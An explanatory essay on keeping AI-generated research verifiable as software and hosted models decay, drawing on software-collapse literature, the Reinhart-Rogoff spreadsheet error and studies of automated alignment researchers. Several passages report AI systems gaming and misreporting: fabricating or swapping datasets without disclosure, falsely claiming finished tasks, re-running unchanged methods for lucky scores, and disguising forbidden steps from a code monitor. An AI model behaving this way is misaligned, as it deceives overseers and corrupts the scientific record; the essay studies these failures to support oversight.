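# Keeping machine-generated research verifiable after its code and environment decay

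## What machine-generated research leaves behind, and how it decays

Machine-generated research is research in which an AI system does most of the steps between a question and a written result. A well-known example, The AI Scientist, produces research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, and writes and reviews the manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that one of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments on making AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine of them, which worked for a total of 800 hours.

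At first, a person or another AI system can check a machine-generated result by reading the files the run produced and running the code again. This gets harder over time, because code that ran in the week of publication may not run five years later, websites close, and companies withdraw the AI models that an experiment used. Anyone checking an old result, or deciding now what a future checker will need, has to know what the files are and what goes wrong with them.

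There is a lot of research to check. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) lists advanced AI tools among the causes. On October 1, arXiv began limiting how much each submitter may post, but 42,000 papers still arrived that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). These totals include both human and machine work, in unknown proportions.

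### The files behind a paper

The paper is usually the smallest part of what a run leaves. The run also leaves the code the agent wrote, the data it collected or generated, the scores in the paper's tables, logs, and often a trained model (a large file of numbers adjusted during training). It also leaves the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's reasoning text, commands, tool results, and outputs. All of these are artifacts, meaning digital objects that a result depends on. A package is the set of artifacts that someone deposits together so that others can check one result.

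*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives an unusually complete inventory of what a machine-run study can leave behind. Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University had a coding agent choose its own research question and take the study through to a finished paper, five times, with no research advice from people. Each run had to leave its plans, saved before the experiments that used them; a timeline; every claim with its evidence; every request to an outside AI model, with the reply and the cost; a description of the computing environment; and one script that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling any AI model. Avoiding those calls matters because the outside models were hosted services, which may no longer be available when someone checks the work.

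The fifth run shows how such files are useful. The research agent had asked whether satellite embeddings, which condense a year of observations of a place into a list of numbers, help to match wetlands with similar water regimes. The abstract of its first draft reported a gain. A reviewing agent from another model family, which had the records as well as the draft, reran the study and got the same numbers and a byte-identical paper. But the research agent's plan had called for control tests with shuffled embeddings and other random seeds, and these produced changes as large as the real data did. Under a rule the research agent had written before it saw any results, the claim needed a qualification, which the abstract lacked. The revised paper concluded that a gain due to the embeddings "was not established".

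Luo and colleagues, whose work Fujimura cites, found something similar for a wider range of problems. They report that badly chosen benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, misused metrics and results selected after the fact are all much easier to detect in logs and code than in the finished paper. If that is right, an overseer who keeps only the paper has lost most of the evidence of error.

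There are two ways to use what remains. Rerunning a result means running the original code again on the original data. Reimplementing a method means writing new code from its description to test the claim. This is possible even when the original code is gone, but if the reimplementation fails, it may be unclear whether the claim was false or the description incomplete. The literature often uses "replicate" and "reproduce" for these activities, but inconsistently. Lin and Zhang (2020), in *Reproducibility is a Process, not an Achievement*, follow the Association for Computing Machinery in using "replicability" for reruns, so they add a "sic" when they quote an earlier project that promised anyone could "reproduce" its runs with a single script.

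A rerun needs the code, the data and the environment. The environment is the operating system, libraries (collections of ready-made functions), drivers, hardware and online services that the code needs to run. A dependency is a piece of software, data or service, made by someone else, that the code relies on. Many researchers now try to preserve the software part of the environment with a tool called Docker. A Dockerfile is a text file of instructions for installing an operating system, libraries and code. Following those instructions once produces a container image, a stored snapshot of the exact files installed that day. Someone who follows the same instructions three years later may get whatever versions the download servers offer then.

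Two other tools, hashes and persistent identifiers, apply to single files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Fujimura's packages include a list of hashes so that a later reader can confirm that every file is the one the agent left. Hashes don't help the reader find a file, but a persistent identifier can. An identifier such as the DOI printed on most journal articles is meant to keep working when the object moves, because the holder of the object can update the address behind it. It doesn't prove that the file is unaltered.

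### Why untouched software stops working

Decay is the loss of the ability to find an artifact, run it or get the same result from it, even though nobody has edited it. Programmers have long called this software rot. Konrad Hinsen, a computational scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, thinks the term is misleading about the cause, and in *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017) he proposed "software collapse" instead. Unlike rotten food, an old program is the same as on the day its author saved it, and its hash would confirm this. The things it depends on have changed, so Hinsen compares the program to a house in an earthquake. In a later article, *Dealing With Software Collapse*, he lists these dependencies as the hardware, the operating system, the programming languages and the libraries.

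Hinsen divides scientific software into four layers, each dependent on all the layers beneath it. The top layer is project-specific software, which consists of the scripts, notebooks and small utilities written for one study. Almost nobody maintains this code once the study is over. Nearly everything a research agent writes belongs to this layer, and agents write a lot. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system whose agents wrote, modified and ran training scripts across more than 220 experiments, and it seems unlikely that anyone will maintain all those scripts.

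The layer below the scripts contains the tools of a single discipline, and the layer below that contains scientific infrastructure that many disciplines share, such as NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. The lowest software layer contains nonscientific software, including operating systems and compilers (programs that turn source code into machine-executable code), which scientists use on the same terms as everyone else.

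Lin and Zhang found failures in several layers of software at once. In 2015 a group of search engine researchers had assembled a repository with one script per engine, each meant to rebuild that engine's index and regenerate its published scores. Four years later Lin and Zhang tried the scripts on a server from 2017 and one from 2019, and only one of the seven systems still worked as delivered on the newer server. ATIRE did not compile there because the newer compiler applied a later version of C++ in which some names clashed, and JASS failed too because it depends on ATIRE. Lucene's developers had worked around a Java bug with an undocumented internal function, but the workaround no longer worked in Java 11. Galago broke on both servers, apparently inside a custom framework that few people outside the project had ever used.

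Online services do not belong to any single layer of Hinsen's stack, because code in any layer may call them. The script for the engine MG4J failed at its first step because of link rot; the file it was meant to download was no longer at the given address. Libraries are affected too. *Version 0.20*, the 2018 release notes for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, announces the end of a function for fetching datasets because mldata.org, the site that hosted them, had closed. For an AI agent's experiments, the service most likely to disappear is the hosted model.

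Changes in hardware can also invalidate a finding, even if the code still runs. Lin and Zhang give the example of an algorithm that is faster than another on magnetic disks but may lose that advantage once the data fit in memory.

Hinsen gives partly commercial reasons for the constant change in the software that research code depends on. Change creates demand for new products and helps platform owners keep control of their platforms. Security fixes also force changes in the software built on top of them. But he blames scientists too, for assuming that stability is impossible anyway and that one more incompatible change hardly matters. He infers that stability is possible from the banks, which have kept COBOL programs running for decades. Elsewhere, Hinsen asks why 40-year-old Fortran code is easier to run than ten-year-old Python, and doubts that growing complexity is the root cause. Scientists'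 record-keeping habits make the problem worse. In a reply to readers under *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*, he notes that scientists typically list their dependencies with no version number, or with something like "2.3 or higher", and then regularly update everything on their machines.

Hinsen compares software to a house in an earthquake zone. Developers can accept that a program will not last, repair it whenever the software beneath it changes, design it to withstand those changes, or build it on a stable foundation. No one has a proven technique for withstanding the changes, and stable foundations are scarce and impose unwelcome restrictions, so most developers choose continual repair. That suits a library with active maintainers, but the scripts that depend on it have none, so they soon stop working. People may still need those scripts. Hinsen's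 example is LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. If doubts about its analysis arise in ten years, someone will want to see exactly what the code did. Coding agents have made repair much easier since Hinsen wrote, but a repaired script is no longer quite the script that produced the result.

### Loud and silent failure

Two very different things can happen to such a script. Suppose someone wrote the following in 2018, using the library versions of the time.

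```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.ensemble import RandomForestClassifier

X = np.loadtxt("features.csv", delimiter=",", dtype=np.float)
y = np.loadtxt("labels.csv", delimiter=",", dtype=int)

model = RandomForestClassifier(random_state=0)
model.fit(X[:800], y[:800])
print(model.score(X[800:], y[800:]))
```

The script reads a table of measurements and a list of labels, trains a random forest on the first 800 rows, and prints the share of the remaining rows that the forest labels correctly. A random forest averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training data.

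With current libraries, the script stops at the line that loads the features because `np.float`, an alias for Python's own `float`, no longer exists. NumPy's developers deprecated it in version 1.20 and removed it in 1.24, according to the release notes. The repair takes a minute. The error message, quoted in a bug report for another library, *Error with numpy >= 1.24 (numpy.float removed)*, gives the cause and the fix, which is to write `float` instead. This change "will not modify any behavior and is safe". A comment in NumPy's test code explains that the developers made the message so long to help people who had missed the earlier warnings.

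The script now runs to the end and prints an accuracy, but for a different model from the original. The script doesn't set the number of trees, so it uses the library's default, which changed from 10 to 100 in scikit-learn 0.22, according to the documentation for *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*. Setting `random_state=0` doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the random draws, not the number of trees.

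Changing the default from ten trees to a hundred can alter which cases a study flags. For each case, the forest reports a probability by averaging over its *T* trees. By default the trees grow until every leaf is pure, so each tree contributes either 0 or 1, and ten trees can only yield 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A user complained of this in 2017, and Mueller (2017), in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point*, agreed that the default was too small "for basically all applications". If a randomly grown tree has a 73 percent chance of voting yes on a case, the forest's reported probability scatters around 0.73 with a standard deviation of √(0.73 × 0.27 / *T*), which is about 0.14 for ten trees and 0.04 for a hundred. If the study flags every case that scores 0.75 or more, the old forest may well flag this one with eight votes out of ten, while the new forest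 leaves it unflagged with 73 out of a hundred. The new default is better, but the study used the old one.

The `np.float` error is a loud failure, meaning decay that stops the code. The change in the forest is a silent failure, because the code still runs but gives a different result. A loud failure takes up an auditor's time but is unlikely to mislead, because it produces no result. A silent failure produces a number, and if that number is close to the published one, the auditor may record the original model as confirmed even though nobody has rerun it. If the number is far off, the auditor cannot tell from it alone whether the original claim was wrong or the library has since changed, and may wrongly fault sound work. An automatic check that tests only whether the code finishes without an error will always pass a silent failure. The example also shows that fixing a loud failure can expose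 a silent one, since the forest gave no output to misread until the script could load its data.

Developers do warn users about changes, but an auditor may miss the warnings. Version 0.20 of scikit-learn displayed one whenever a script relied on the old default number of trees, but an auditor who goes straight from an earlier version to a current one will never see it. The release notes for scikit-learn 0.20.0 list fifteen functions and model types that may behave differently on the same data with the same settings, and add that the list may be incomplete. They also note that the default number of portions in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out portions of the data, will rise from three to five. The release also corrected two wrong data points in the iris dataset, a standard teaching example included with the library, so a script can get different data without any change to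 its own files.

The search-engine study also had silent differences. On the 2017 server, the script for the engine Indri ran without modification, and for one set of queries it gave an average precision (a measure of how well the engine ranks relevant documents) of 0.2746. The 2015 paper had reported 0.2597. Lin and Zhang call the differences in Indri's scores slight, but this one changes which engine ranks higher on those queries. The published figures put Indri just behind ATIRE, which scored 0.2616, and the rerun puts it clearly ahead. Lin and Zhang don't explain the difference. The environment may have changed, or the 2015 table may have been wrong from the start, and the rerun alone isn't enough to tell which.

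## Deciding which results must stay checkable

Keeping a package in working order costs time and money, so an institution whose agents run hundreds of experiments has to choose which results to protect. The reason for protecting any of them is an argument about oversight, meaning people's ability to find and correct errors in the work of AI systems:

1. Some errors in machine-generated research pass the first review.
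2. Better reviewers or better tools could find some of these errors later.
3. A later check needs the artifacts.
4. The artifacts decay.
5. Therefore some errors that people could have found will stay hidden, and decisions will go on resting on them.

The search-engine scripts that broke within four years leave little doubt that artifacts decay. The other premises are less certain, and each holds more for some results than for others.

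### Errors that the first reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that reviewers will miss serious errors in automated alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on aligning their own successors. At each step, agents and human researchers produce an overall safety assessment estimating the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy that agent, and it helps to assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues think these assessments could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

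The trouble comes from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear criteria of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. People get such things wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why an agent's errors are harder to see:

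- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would not make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- An argument that a superintelligent system is safe may use concepts that no human can follow.
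- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Shared errors matter most when someone combines the evidence from several papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. As an invented example, suppose an assessor starts at even odds and each paper halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, together they bring the odds down to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how AI agents behave, and that the theory still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong once all the results are in. If the theory is wrong, the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5 percent, which is fifty times higher even if none of the ten papers contains a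 mistake.

An assessor needs to know which papers share an assumption in order to allow for it. This can become urgent years later. If a future model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed no model could do this will no longer be convincing, and someone will have to identify all those studies at once.

Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with only a few measurements. They cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29 percent of samples. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

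A reader who has only the finished paper may not notice that an AI research system changed its data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo et al., 2025) gives examples from two such systems. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the dataset it had received. In another, it made up a dataset to save time, according to its logs. The papers it wrote mentioned neither change. The AI Scientist v2 also replaced or cut down its datasets in several runs. In three of those runs it reported 100 percent accuracy, which should have been practically impossible on the test data it was given, because the researchers had deliberately corrupted 20 or 30 percent of the labels. The researchers found the substitutions by inspecting the code and logs.

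In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work came about. A reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims or by checking the professors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, and that this evidence may be harder to get for an AI.

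Decay makes verification even harder. Libraries and preprint servers preserve the paper, which is the output, but usually nobody preserves the code, discarded runs and trajectory, which are evidence of the process. Carlsmith's process evidence also includes studies of how an AI behaves on tasks that people can check, and nobody can start such a study once the model is no longer available.

### Errors that later reviewers find

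In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 percent of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1 percent a year between 1946 and 2009. Countries with less debt had grown by 2.8 percent a year or more. Advocates of austerity emphasized this finding. Paul Ryan's budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, cited it as its only evidence on the effects of high public debt.

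Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to replicate Reinhart and Rogoff's figures for a term paper. They had put their country data online, but not the exact series, years and methods they had used. In April 2013 they sent the working spreadsheet to Herndon and his professors, Ash and Pollin, who used it with him to nearly reproduce the published numbers and find what was wrong with them (*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, 2013). A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon, Ash and Pollin calculated that the heavily indebted countries had grown by 2.2 percent a year.

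The famous formula error was a small part of the problem, although Adrian Monck blames it for the whole result in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). On its own, it lowers the average only from 2.2 to 1.9 percent. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they had given every country equal weight, however long it had spent above the 90 percent line. New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent, therefore counted as much as 19 years of British growth. Either choice alone also lowers the average to 1.9 percent, but the two together lower it to 0.3. The faulty formula then lowers it to zero, and a copying error lowers it by another tenth of a point, to the published figure.

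Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error and defended the weighting. The spreadsheet let economists find the error and also debate choices they could not see before. Nobody could have found the missing years by reading the 2010 paper, which did not mention them. But the discovery took three years, and it depended on Reinhart and Rogoff still having the file and agreeing to share it.

Checks of many articles give better evidence of how often kept files expose errors than one famous case does. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) describe checks they organised of 110 peer-reviewed articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The checking teams could reproduce the published results about 85 percent of the time, yet they found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some errors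 were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a wrongly labelled treatment variable. The true share of studies with errors is probably higher, since many packages lacked the raw data or the code that cleaned it.

Better reviewers also seem to find more problems. Teams with more coding experience found that fewer results survived reasonable changes to the analysis. Less experienced teams were more likely to pick a paper because they doubted it, so the difference is not simply due to experienced teams choosing weaker papers.

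A later check may find an error too late. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists can recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them, whereas an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned AI before anyone notices the flaw. Carlsmith likewise warns that developers who rely on a flawed safety case might not get a second try. Later checks therefore cannot replace a careful check before deployment, and they are most useful for results that will continue to inform new decisions.

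### What each check needs

Whether a later check needs the artifacts depends on the kind of check, and the table lists five kinds. A formal proof (last row) is written in a language that lets a program verify every step.

| Check | What it can reveal | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record: paper, code, logs and trajectory | Undisclosed choices, discarded runs, code that differs from the described method | Loss of the files; broken software does no harm, because nothing has to run |
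| Recomputing the reported figures from saved outputs | Mistakes in scoring, averaging and statistics | Loss of the outputs, or of the notes that explain what they are |
| Rerunning the original code on the original data | Whether this code and data really give the published result, and how much it varies between runs | Loud and silent failures; withdrawal of a hosted model |
| Reimplementing the method from its description | Bugs in the original code, and claims that hold for only one implementation | An incomplete description; loss of the data or model that the claim is about |
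| Checking a formal proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions | Incompatible changes in the proof checker or its libraries |

Reading and recomputing were enough for Herndon and his professors because a spreadsheet holds the data, formulas and results in one file. They could look at a formula, correct it and see the average change. An agent's experiment, however, usually includes steps that nobody can recompute, such as a request to a hosted model. If the agent saved the replies, an auditor can still rescore them, and Fujimura's regeneration script makes this possible.

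Decay usually removes some checks before others. Rerunning the code often becomes impossible within a few years, but people can still read the files and recompute results from the saved outputs for as long as someone keeps them. An agent that had fabricated its saved outputs could pass both of these remaining checks, and only someone who generated new outputs would find out. Proof checking is also incomplete, because a program can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to read those definitions to judge whether the theorem means what the paper claims.

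Even recent work can fail silently. One team in Brodeur and colleagues' project reran a study in a different version of the same statistical software, and the size and significance of the estimates changed noticeably.

### Objections to keeping the artifacts

Many machine learning results become obsolete before their code breaks, and often nobody in 2030 will want to rerun a 2026 experiment on a small model that has no users left. But the evidence that people relied on to trust a model can still matter after the model is replaced. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. If the assessment of Agent 1 was wrong, all the later assessments depend on work by an agent that nobody should have trusted, even if its developer retired it long ago. Errors can also spread through measures of success.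 Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start devising their own alignment metrics, and any flaw in a metric will affect all the research that optimises for it.

Old projects can also be useful even if no one still believes their results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents and oversight methods on completed research whose answers are already known. For example, they propose giving an agent the code, notes and intermediate documents from a finished project and measuring how well it continues the work, which is possible only if those files have been kept.

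Another objection is that a rerun repeats the original mistake. The team at Ready Tensor argues in *AI Magazine* that regenerating a paper's results from its own repository shows only that the work is repeatable, and that validation requires an independent team to verify that the work is correct. Brodeur and colleagues' figures support this, since they found a high rate of successful reruns and many coding errors in the same set of articles. Reimplementation is a stronger test of a claim than a rerun.

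A failed reimplementation is also hard to interpret without the original code. When Herndon could not match the published growth rates, his professor Robert Pollin at first assumed that the mistake was Herndon's rather than the eminent economists'. The economists' spreadsheet showed that the mistake was theirs. In Brodeur and colleagues' project, some teams rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. Of 23 such attempts, three produced major differences and ten produced minor ones. Teams that also examined the original code found two of the major differences. Even if AI agents make reimplementation easy, someone will still have to explain the mismatches.

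The hardest objection to answer is that sharing code may discourage people from testing a claim independently. In *Open Artifacts, Closed Research* (2026), Gavornik, Marcincinova and Havrila examine a line of five follow-up publications on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to users. Researchers reused earlier code and evaluation methods, along with their errors. The results agreed because they came from the same faulty code, and this agreement gave an illusion of progress. Gavornik and colleagues conclude that easy-to-use artifacts can discourage people from rebuilding a method from scratch, which might have exposed the errors.

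This single case was chosen because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. AI agents could easily make it more common. The automated alignment researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) post their code to a shared forum so that other agents can extend it instead of starting again. An unnoticed bug in popular code could spread through dozens of experiments in a day or two.

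A team can write its own version from the description alone, record its result, and only then open the original package to explain any difference. This seems better than withholding the code, which would also remove the means of tracing the bug.

### The backlog

There are probably too many results for reviewers to check them all while the code still runs, which would avoid many of these difficulties. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods for reducing faults such as deception and sycophancy in AI models. Suppose that a person needs four hours to check one method, including reading the write-up and the code, repeating the half-hour of training and comparing the scores. Checking all the methods would take 6,404 hours, or more than three years for one reviewer working 2,000 hours a year. The reviewer would reach the average method after about a year and a half.

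The four-hour figure is an assumption and may be too low. The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' project spent an average of 13 days on each article, although this varied enormously and they were testing alternative analyses as well as looking for errors. At that rate, one team would need about 83 years to check the 1,601 methods. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but the agents can add to it faster, since each worked for at most 48 hours in the main experiments.

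A small spot check can give a rough estimate of how common cheating is, but it misses most cases. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. A random sample of 100 methods would take 400 hours to check and would contain, on average, two or three of those 39, leaving more than thirty unexamined. If the sample turns up a problem, reviewers have to go back to the rest, and they can do so only if the rest is still checkable.

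AI can do much of the reading, as that monitor did. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their reasoning, but warns that future models might not. If someone keeps the trajectories, an overseer who comes to distrust the 2026 monitor can run a better one on them.

### What to keep, and for how long

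Reading and recomputing take the least effort and remain possible the longest, so it makes sense to keep what they require for every result: the paper, the code, the saved outputs, the scores and the trajectory. These are mostly text and tables, which usually take up much less space than trained models and container images.

Failed runs must stay checkable too. Chen and colleagues note that their best method's score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a normal distribution, the top score would exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations. An auditor needs all the scores to estimate this bias. AI systems can also choose winners badly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports an experiment in which The AI Scientist v2 had to pick one of five candidate projects. When the researchers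 rearranged the scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, the system picked that candidate in 49 percent of trials. It never picked the worst candidate when the scores were in their normal order. An auditor needs the four rejected projects to detect such a choice.

Keeping a package able to run takes the most resources. The strongest candidates for this are results that support a decision to deploy a model, along with the metrics, datasets and code that many other studies reuse. Keeping a result checkable also matters more when an error in it would otherwise go unnoticed. The next person to use a change meant to speed up training will notice if it doesn't work, but people may not find out that an honesty test fails to predict a model's behavior in deployment until the model has done harm. Another consideration is how hard the work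 would be to redo. Anyone with the code and a copy of the original model can repeat half an hour of training, but nobody can recreate the replies of a withdrawn model, so the agent has to save them at the time.

If an agent selects which results must stay checkable, people have to trust its judgement of which results are important. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for a similar case, in which an agent picks out a few key papers for a safety assessment. A partial safeguard is to draw a random sample from the results that the agent ranked low and keep those packages runnable as well. If reviewers later find important errors among them, they will know that the ranking was unreliable.

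Apart from any legal minimum, the term for keeping a package runnable could be counted from the last use of its results. A fixed term from publication suits the purpose badly, since politicians were still relying on Reinhart and Rogoff's figures three years after publication, and a safety result could stay in use longer. A package would stay runnable while any deployed model, current safety assessment or working metric depended on it, and for a few years afterwards so that reviewers could get through the backlog. Archivists can apply this rule only if they know which decisions rest on which results, so whoever writes a safety assessment has to list the packages behind it.

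## Recording what a result depends on and how the AI reached it

An agent has to save the web pages it reads and the replies it receives as it works, so whoever runs it must decide beforehand what to record. The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is a good test case because they kept careful records and still relied on many things they did not control.

### Training ten faults out of small models

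Chen and colleagues chose ten faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each fault, they picked a small open-weights model (one that anyone can download and keep) that clearly had it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to remove the fault through training. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model on one GPU, got a score from a separate evaluator, and tried again. The rules barred agents from using questions from the benchmarks that produced the score or imitating a larger model.

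The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. For one benchmark,

closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

On RAGTruth, a test of whether a model invents details that its source lacks, the untrained model scored 0.577. A trained model that scored 0.80 would have closed 0.223 / 0.423, or 53 percent, of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that makes no progress on one of them gets zero overall. The formula is sensitive to small changes in the scoring software. A hallucination detector, which is itself a trained model, marks the RAGTruth answers. If a later version of the detector raised the untrained model's score to 0.62 and left the trained model's at 0.80, the same method would seem to close only 47 percent of the gap.

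The winning methods closed from 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of a goal instead of pursuing the goal). For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers did worse. They had up to eight hours per idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data that closed 65 percent of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

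Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general ability, but their test for damage was weak. On 200 instruction-following prompts, all ten winning methods lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed because the confidence intervals were wide. They write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". A more sensitive test would compare the trained and untrained models prompt by prompt, which removes the noise from some prompts being harder than others. This requires the saved answers, because the published percentages don't show results for individual prompts.

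### What a checker would need in 2031

Suppose someone doubts one of these results in 2031 and wants to check it. The table lists what the result depended on and how each item could disappear or change.

| Dependency | Use in the study | How a checker could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weights target models, such as Gemma-2-2B | The agents trained them; larger ones served for later tests | The host removes the files, or replaces them under the same name and nobody kept a hash |
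| Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Test on a production-grade model | Anthropic deletes it; outsiders never had it |
| Benchmarks | Three to five per fault for scoring, one hidden, three for general ability | Maintainers correct or withdraw questions; the exact subset goes missing |
| Training data | Public datasets, and text that the target models generated | The datasets close; nobody saved the generated text, and a new sample differs |
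| Evaluator | Loaded each trained model, ran the benchmarks and computed the score | Library updates cause loud or silent failures; some scorers call a hosted model |
| GPU | One Nvidia H200, about half an hour per method | Providers retire it; a newer GPU rounds differently and fits more training into half an hour |
| Web pages | Agents read them for the survey and before each proposal | Link rot, or content drift (the link opens something else); searches return other pages |
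| Claude Opus 4.8 | Researcher; monitor of each method's code; second reader of suspicious trajectories | Anthropic withdraws the model or changes what its name refers to |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Librarian that wrote the survey; auditor and judge in simulated conversations | As for Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | First reader of trajectories; researcher in the production-grade test | As for Opus 4.8 |

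Chen and colleagues barred the agents from generating training data with a Claude model so that any gain would come from the method itself. The rule also means that retraining a model with one of the winning methods doesn't depend on Claude, which is a hosted service.

Scoring the retrained model is harder. Some benchmarks use fixed rules, but others need a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's outputs. The original judge for HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, runs on the researcher's own machine, so a checker could keep a copy. To fit the scoring into about half an hour, Chen and colleagues replaced such judges with stronger hosted ones, after confirming that these reproduced the original grading. This saved time in 2026, but it made the scoring depend on models that only their owners can preserve. Once a hosted judge is retired, it cannot score new answers, but if the evaluator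 saved the old answers along with the verdicts, a checker could still give those answers to the original local judge.

Nobody will be able to repeat the search for methods exactly. A 2031 agent could replace Opus 4.8, but it may have read the published paper, which describes the winning ideas and names the hidden benchmarks. The trajectories of the 2026 agents are therefore the only evidence of how agents without that knowledge found the methods. They are hard to interpret on their own, because each attempt began in a fresh session and the agent used a memory file to carry over what it had learned. To see why an agent chose its fortieth method, a checker needs the memory file, the leaderboard and the forum as they stood then, so saving only their final versions isn't enough.

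The web pages may matter less than the notes on them. Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they cut off the agents' internet access in a sycophancy run, but leaving out the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. These were single runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. The survey entries are small files with step-by-step recipes and are easy to keep, though a checker who suspects that a librarian agent misread a paper will also need the paper.

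Small settings need an explanation as well as a value. The best human proposal for reducing deception specified "eager" attention, a slower way of running one part of the model, and explained that faster versions skip a step in Gemma-2 and so corrupt the training. The winning agent's write-up specifies the same setting without giving a reason. Someone repairing the agent's code in 2031 might well switch to a faster version and not notice the problem, because the training would still run to the end.

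### Descriptions frozen before the results

The most useful records in the August study come from the order in which things had to happen:

1. The agent wrote a short paper describing its method, with the training objective, data, settings and reasons for expecting it to work, but no results.
2. The system froze this text under an identifier that nobody could reassign to another version.
3. A monitor read the code and checked that it broke no rules. Another compared the code with the description and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the description left out something a reader would need to reproduce the run.
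4. Approval applied to that exact code. If the agent edited it, the monitor had to approve it again.
5. The agent trained the model, and the evaluator scored it only if the method had approval.
6. The result went to the forum with the original description and a snapshot of the code.

This order keeps an agent from changing its account of a method to suit the score. It also gives anyone who later reimplements the method a description that another model has already compared with the code. The descriptions are still uneven. Chen and colleagues later used a simple text search to look for the size of each method's training set, and found it in 1,449 of the 1,601 descriptions. They point out that the size a description states may differ from what the code loaded.

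A frozen description can also be false. A later scan of the trajectories flagged 39 cases as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer, with some cases counted in two categories. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none won.

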